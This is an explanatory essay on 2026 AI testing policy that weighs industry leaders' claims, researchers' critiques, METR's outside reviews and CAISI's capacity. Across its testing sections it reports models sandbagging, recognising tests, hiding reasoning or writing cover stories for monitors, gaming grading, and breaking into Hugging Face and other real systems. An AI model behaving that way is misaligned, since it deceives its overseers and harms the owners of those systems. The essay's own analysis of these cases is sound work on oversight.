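Government approval could be especially hard on open-weight models. Nobody can recall them after release, so an agency has to get the decision right the first time, including for versions that other people will modify. Cautious officials might refuse most of the powerful open models, even if no law banned them. American developers would then stop publishing their best ones, and the country's universities and start-ups would use Chinese models instead. This may already be happening for other reasons. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the leading closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi was about three months behind.

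Microsoft would avoid this by exempting at least some open-weight models from testing, which helps explain how it could sign the letter in July and call for compulsory tests in December. But the exemption would be risky if it included the most capable models. A better rule might allow every open model unless it gave people a specific dangerous ability they could not already get elsewhere. Most open models would pass easily, and an American developer would not have to withhold something a Chinese competitor had already published.

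#### Rules that stop at the border

The letter's supporters can also argue that approval is pointless because Americans could still download a foreign model with the same abilities. Zuckerberg does not want the government to restrict such downloads, and the government would struggle to stop them once copies had spread.

American rules can still delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Suppose a closed American model gains a dangerous new hacking ability in January and Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months holds. Anyone could download a model with similar abilities by July or August. If officials had kept open-weight copies of the American model off the internet until then, defenders would have had half a year to repair their systems. After August the restriction would achieve almost nothing, which is a good reason to give it an expiry date.

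This works best against hacking because defenders can use the time to patch software. Half a year would help less against a biological danger unless governments used it to stockpile equipment or prepare vaccines.

Meta's position on openness has changed more than once. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Nolan (2025) in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. On the day of his 2026 memo, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta also gave developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

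Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important for defending computer systems. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everybody used its models. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

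### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Huang told CBS that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. He had earlier described predictions of an apocalypse as not grounded in science. Dina notes that the earlier remark was about the quality of the evidence, while the newer one is a probability. If the science is poor, nobody can be sure that the danger is high or that it is zero.

His claim is also limited to whether AI will end the world by 2030. AI could still shut down a hospital network or help start an epidemic, and most of the leaders' testing plans are meant to catch dangers of that sort. Someone could accept Huang's 0% and still want the government to test models for hacking and biological weapons.

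Huang has a better point about the damage that frightening predictions can do. He told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. In March he had said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). By May he was saying that some chief executives who predict an apocalypse have a "God complex" and that such warnings can cause shortages of essential workers (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, 2026).

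The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made such a mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists a decade later. His error is a reason to doubt confident forecasts about jobs, but it counts less against testing, because tests measure what a model can do now instead of predicting what AI will do later.

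#### What each side stands to gain

The Associated Press reported in Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* that as technology leaders warned in September that their own systems could endanger humanity, people began to ask what those leaders had to gain. An obvious answer is that a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public also implies that it is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and OpenAI had been preparing its own offering earlier in the year.

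The people who play down the danger have just as much money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Meta depends on advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter, though Zuckerberg's memo never uses the word, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Meta has also struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would benefit if it were allowed to train its models on their models' answers, and if free open models made theirs harder to sell.

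What people do at some cost to themselves is usually better evidence of their beliefs than what they say.

| Person | How his position could benefit his company | What is harder to explain by self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Warnings advertise powerful models, and Anthropic can afford to comply with rules | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and refused some military uses of its models |
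| Sam Altman | Warnings advertise powerful models, and a mild federal law could replace stricter state ones | OpenAI put off its share sale and halted the rollout of a model |
| Jensen Huang | Faster AI development sells more chips | He says companies should delay unsafe products |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Open models and distillation help Meta catch up | Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months |

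None of these actions settles the question. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public cost Anthropic sales but brought it enormous publicity. OpenAI may have had financial reasons to postpone its share sale. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the idea that they are warning people in order to get rich, though they may still want the company to beat its rivals.

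Zuckerberg's delay of Muse complicates his own argument. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg replied that every company already had the incentive to move at a safe pace and faced "significant liability" if it caused harm. He wrote that Meta had put safety first and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without being forced to. But Meta chose to wait several months, and Zuckerberg had warned in August that making American companies wait one month could endanger the country's lead. He could reply that Meta was behind its competitors, so its delay did not affect the lead. But then the delay is weak evidence of what a leading company would do.

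His point about liability also has limits. No company could pay compensation for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters that the testing plans are meant to prevent.

#### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive is a good reason to discount a claim that depends on trusting the speaker. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Huang puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Both figures are personal judgements by men with a great deal of money at stake, so neither should carry much weight in a decision about the law.

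But a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Anthropic gained from announcing that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws. Mozilla and Britain's AI Security Institute also got impressive results when they tried the model themselves, and those results do not depend on Amodei's motives. Similarly, Zuckerberg's interest in faster releases does not make him wrong about China, and anyone can check his claim against the measured gap between the models.

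Motive matters much more in deciding who should do the testing. Anthropic and Meta would each gain if a lenient evaluator passed their next model, even though Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about how dangerous AI is. That is a reason not to let either company choose its own evaluator, and it applies equally to the voluntary accord that Huang and Zuckerberg were willing to sign.

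## What researchers and laboratory staff say about testing

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg all stand to gain or lose money from rules on testing. Academic researchers usually have less at stake, and employees who criticise their companies may risk their jobs. Many people in both groups doubt that testing a model before release would prevent a disaster, while others think the leaders are worried about the wrong dangers.

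### Researchers who want more than tests

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. They wanted the ban to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. Steve Bannon and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed.

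Most testing schemes let a developer build a model first and test it for danger afterwards. Under the ban, a developer could not start building a superintelligence until scientists were satisfied. That would avoid having to test a system that can already deceive its testers. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a training plan exactly how capable a model will be. The signatories also did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed.

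Bengio, who doesn't reject testing, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The 2026 edition warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Hinton has said that companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research, far more than they do now.

In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Paul Christiano told the same audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and later led safety work at the government institute that became CAISI.

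Christiano worries that training rewards a model for high scores, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for helping people. A model may then learn to game the grading, and a good result on a safety test could come from the model having learned to look good to whoever is marking it. Christiano's three-year forecast is a personal judgement, like the leaders' estimates. There is better evidence for models gaming tests, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to one.

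### Researchers who think the leaders misdescribe the danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did. Inventors may improve a technology quickly, but businesses and governments take years to reorganise their work around it, which gives society time to adapt. They prefer ordinary regulation and "resilience", meaning making society better able to withstand harm from any source.

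Some researchers doubt that a developer can make a model safe by itself, because the model often lacks the information it would need to recognize misuse. A marketing department and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, and the model cannot tell them apart. An email filter, however, may detect that one of the messages went to 10,000 strangers and linked to a fake bank. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about a similar problem, since a request to find flaws in code could come from its maintainer or an attacker.

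Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose licensing and other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such rules would reduce competition and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems, so that one failure would do more damage.

Resilience works even against models that no American regulator sees. A DNA company that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer used Claude, a Chinese model or a textbook. But resilience depends on somebody doing the repairs. By November 2026, software maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, even though everyone agreed they should be fixed.

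The argument from slow adoption is also weakest when applied to AI companies. A hospital may take five years to adopt a new system, but an AI developer can immediately use its newest model to help develop the next one.

In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that calling AI "normal" did not mean its effects would be small or predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who had written a well-known scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. The two sides agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, that transparency and auditing were useful, and that governments should be able to detect a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. Someone can therefore reject most predictions of catastrophe and still want the government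 to examine what AI companies are doing.

#### Present harms

Other researchers think that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the people AI is already hurting. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and promises of abundance are the same kind of hype, because both make the technology seem more powerful than it is. Similarly, Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the promise of artificial general intelligence lets companies put off questions about who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it.

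The complaint about priorities does not depend on the claim that AI's abilities are mostly hype, which has become harder to defend given what models did in 2026. CAISI's tests for hacking and weapons would not reveal that an employer's software was unfairly rejecting older applicants. An auditor needs records of the software's decisions to find that out.

New York City has required audits of that kind for automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law let employers decide whether their software was covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. A law on frontier models would have the same weakness if developers decided which models to submit.

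Concern about harm to children might unite the two groups of researchers. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that evidence of chatbots harming teenagers had created "a Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. He hoped it would lead to compulsory tests before release, at least for the risk of self-harm. Once such a law existed, legislators could extend it to other dangers.

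These tests would have to resemble the way teenagers use chatbots. In August 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A tester who asks one question at a time might miss a failure that appears only after hundreds of messages.

### The staff letter

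On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It soon had more than 1,200.

They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They argued that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that the world might then need more time. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone.

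The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not say that anyone should do so yet, which probably helped them attract so many names. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than the statement. Some signatories also wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

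The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry:

| Company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark, co-founder |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety |
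| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Zhao's signature is striking because two weeks later Zuckerberg argued against delaying American releases by even a month. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

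That makes the statement less of a staff rebellion than one might assume from the number of names. A sceptic could say that executives were asking the government to solve a problem they were still creating. Competition explains why none of them would stop alone, but they could still design the tools themselves, as Schulman suggested.

Altman told reporters at the time that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The administration has not taken up the signatories' request in its main actions since then. The September accord set no limits on speed, and the channel the United States and China agreed to set up is only for handling AI incidents. The SAFE AI draft in Congress comes closer to the request, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

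### Doubts about the strongest models

Some employees have since been much blunter. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He said that executives expressed more fear in private than in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that senior employees were the most concerned and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

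In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said the companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

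The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. "Many" could mean 50 employees or 1,000. But neither company denied the report in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security.

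One idea under discussion was for companies to keep their most powerful models internal and sell only products made with the models' help. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also give a few companies sole use of the most powerful AI in the world, which Zuckerberg says is the outcome he fears most.

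### Why a clean result proves little

One successful attack in testing is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that an ability is absent. Suppose a model never gives dangerous help in 1,000 test conversations. If it actually gives such help 0.3% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance of that result, so the testers cannot rule out that rate. At that rate, a million similar requests from the public would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

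Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the public's requests resemble the testers'. Attackers look for the requests most likely to work and share the ones that do.

A model might also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether this could be detected in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on purpose. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training a model further on a correct example brought out its full ability, but this sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

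The experiment shows that testers who can only send questions to a model are at a serious disadvantage, so they also need permission to retrain it. People had deliberately trained the models in the experiment to hide their abilities, so it does not show that commercial models do so by themselves.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to see whether they could tell the two apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

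There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying to its users or secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied how strongly the model believed this, it took fewer covert actions as the belief grew stronger. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model behaving better because it believed it was being tested.

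Testers have relied on reading a model's reasoning to notice this, but that may be getting harder. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

A model that assumes everything is a test may also do real damage while believing that nothing is at stake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The cases reflect mistakes by the people who set up the tests at least as much as the models' judgement.

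#### Effort and access

The result of a test also depends on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

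The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. This is progress, because most criminals are less skilled and less patient than the institute's experts. But a team that stopped testing the newer model after six hours would have reported that it had no such weakness.

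A test report is hard to interpret unless it says how long the testers spent, what tools they used and what access they had. A law could require this information even though nobody can say how many hours of testing are enough.

Better measurement may not come quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that people who talk about "verifying" safety have put "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A company can report a good score on such a test, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply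 taught the model to pass.

These limits affect some dangers more than others. Testing whether a model can take over a simulated network gives a fairly clear result, because the attack either works or fails. No comparable test shows whether a model would betray its developer if it had a real chance to succeed.

### Danger before release

Developers use their models for months before selling them, and never sell some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release a system called Model 2, which employees used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 performed noticeably better on many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the earlier step to Mythos.

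A model used inside an AI company may have access to the company's code, computers and unfinished models, unlike an ordinary customer's chatbot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. Testing a model just before release would come too late to address that danger, because the company may already have been using it.

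California's SB 53 already partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have identified from using their models internally. But the state has no power to stop that use, and it relies on the developers' own assessments.

AI companies have begun to invite outside evaluators to look inside them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without its permission. Some problems were found only because an evaluator was involved. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins by its models. While collecting material to share with METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed and then, in August, the fourth break-in, which had happened in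 January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. No team of people could have read that many. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an earlier scan had flagged, so the thoroughness of the search depended partly on the same kind of system Anthropic was investigating.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report gave METR a chance to show what an outside evaluation can achieve. In it, the company argued that its July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. It set out eight claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as the possibility that the models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believed.

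Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

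METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After reading some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's argument relied on several kinds of evidence, each inconclusive. Combining weak evidence works well only if the pieces are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a test catches 70% of such models and never flags a well-aligned one. A model that passes has about a 3% chance of being misaligned. If it passes a second, unrelated test of the same quality, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model passed the first test because it recognised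 that it was being tested, and it can recognise the second too, the chance stays at about 3%. Passing many tests may therefore be little more reassuring than passing one if they can all fail for the same reason.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also temporary. A conclusion that a model is safe because it is weak does not apply to the next model, which developers are trying to make stronger.

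METR found in the review that the risk was probably low but that the evidence was poor. Under Anthropic's proposed law, an agency could act only if an evaluator found a significant risk, so it could have done nothing about the models. A drug regulator with similar findings would refuse approval.

#### How much METR saw

METR called the review "relatively lightweight" because it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had received more information for some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also provided other materials and let METR interview staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company answered more than two dozen questions.

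| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see |
|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | Full report, written answers and staff interviews |
| March 2026, sabotage risk | Full report, other materials and answers to questions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only |
| November 2026, automated research | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks |

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October 2026 review or remove any passage from it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. METR saw much more for the November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evaluators can reach better conclusions with deeper access, but the public may then have to accept them without seeing the reasons.

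METR had taken on the misalignment review before Anthropic offered better terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic is not real oversight because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated someone at the client.

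Critics are right that METR lacks authority, because it can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it. The criticism of its independence is less convincing given METR's conduct, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have called its host's evidence "far from adequate". But other evaluators may be less willing to offend a company that can shut them out, and a law should not depend on evaluators being as firm as METR's staff.

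### How many tests CAISI could do

A government body would have the authority that METR lacks, but CAISI started very small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. At $300,000 a year per specialist, including equipment, the full amount would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for the computing power that large tests require. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

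CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two for each month since it signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. That may not be enough to keep up, even if the five companies with agreements each released four important models a year, for a total of 20. Some of the evaluations were of models already on sale, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and an evaluation can cover only one or two kinds of danger.

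METR spent eleven weeks on a deeper examination at Anthropic. If CAISI spent that long on each of the 20 models, it would need more than four full-time teams to study automated AI research alone, and other specialists for hacking, biology and loss of control. It could save time by examining each company's methods once a year and checking individual models more quickly, though a quick check might miss a sudden improvement.

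Khan found that a draft House bill implied funding of $100 million a year, which would pay for about 330 people at the same rate. That would be a large increase for CAISI but small compared with what the companies spend building the models. Some tests, such as a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices, would still take months however many officials worked on them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

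Outside evaluators also need a company's employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the beginning of October 2026, and the dispute that followed was partly about whether employees could still safely help evaluators in this way. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

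OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR.

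The researchers gave a different account, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its technical staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

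In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking information to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee can break its rules while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not discussing former employees publicly. But because it withheld the details, its remaining staff had to guess what they could safely tell an evaluator, and cautious employees would disclose too little.

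Legislators could make this clearer. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside their company, but not those who report it to an outside evaluator such as METR. A law that required outside evaluations could extend the same protection to employees who answer an evaluator's questions. The company could still forbid them to share the information with anyone else.
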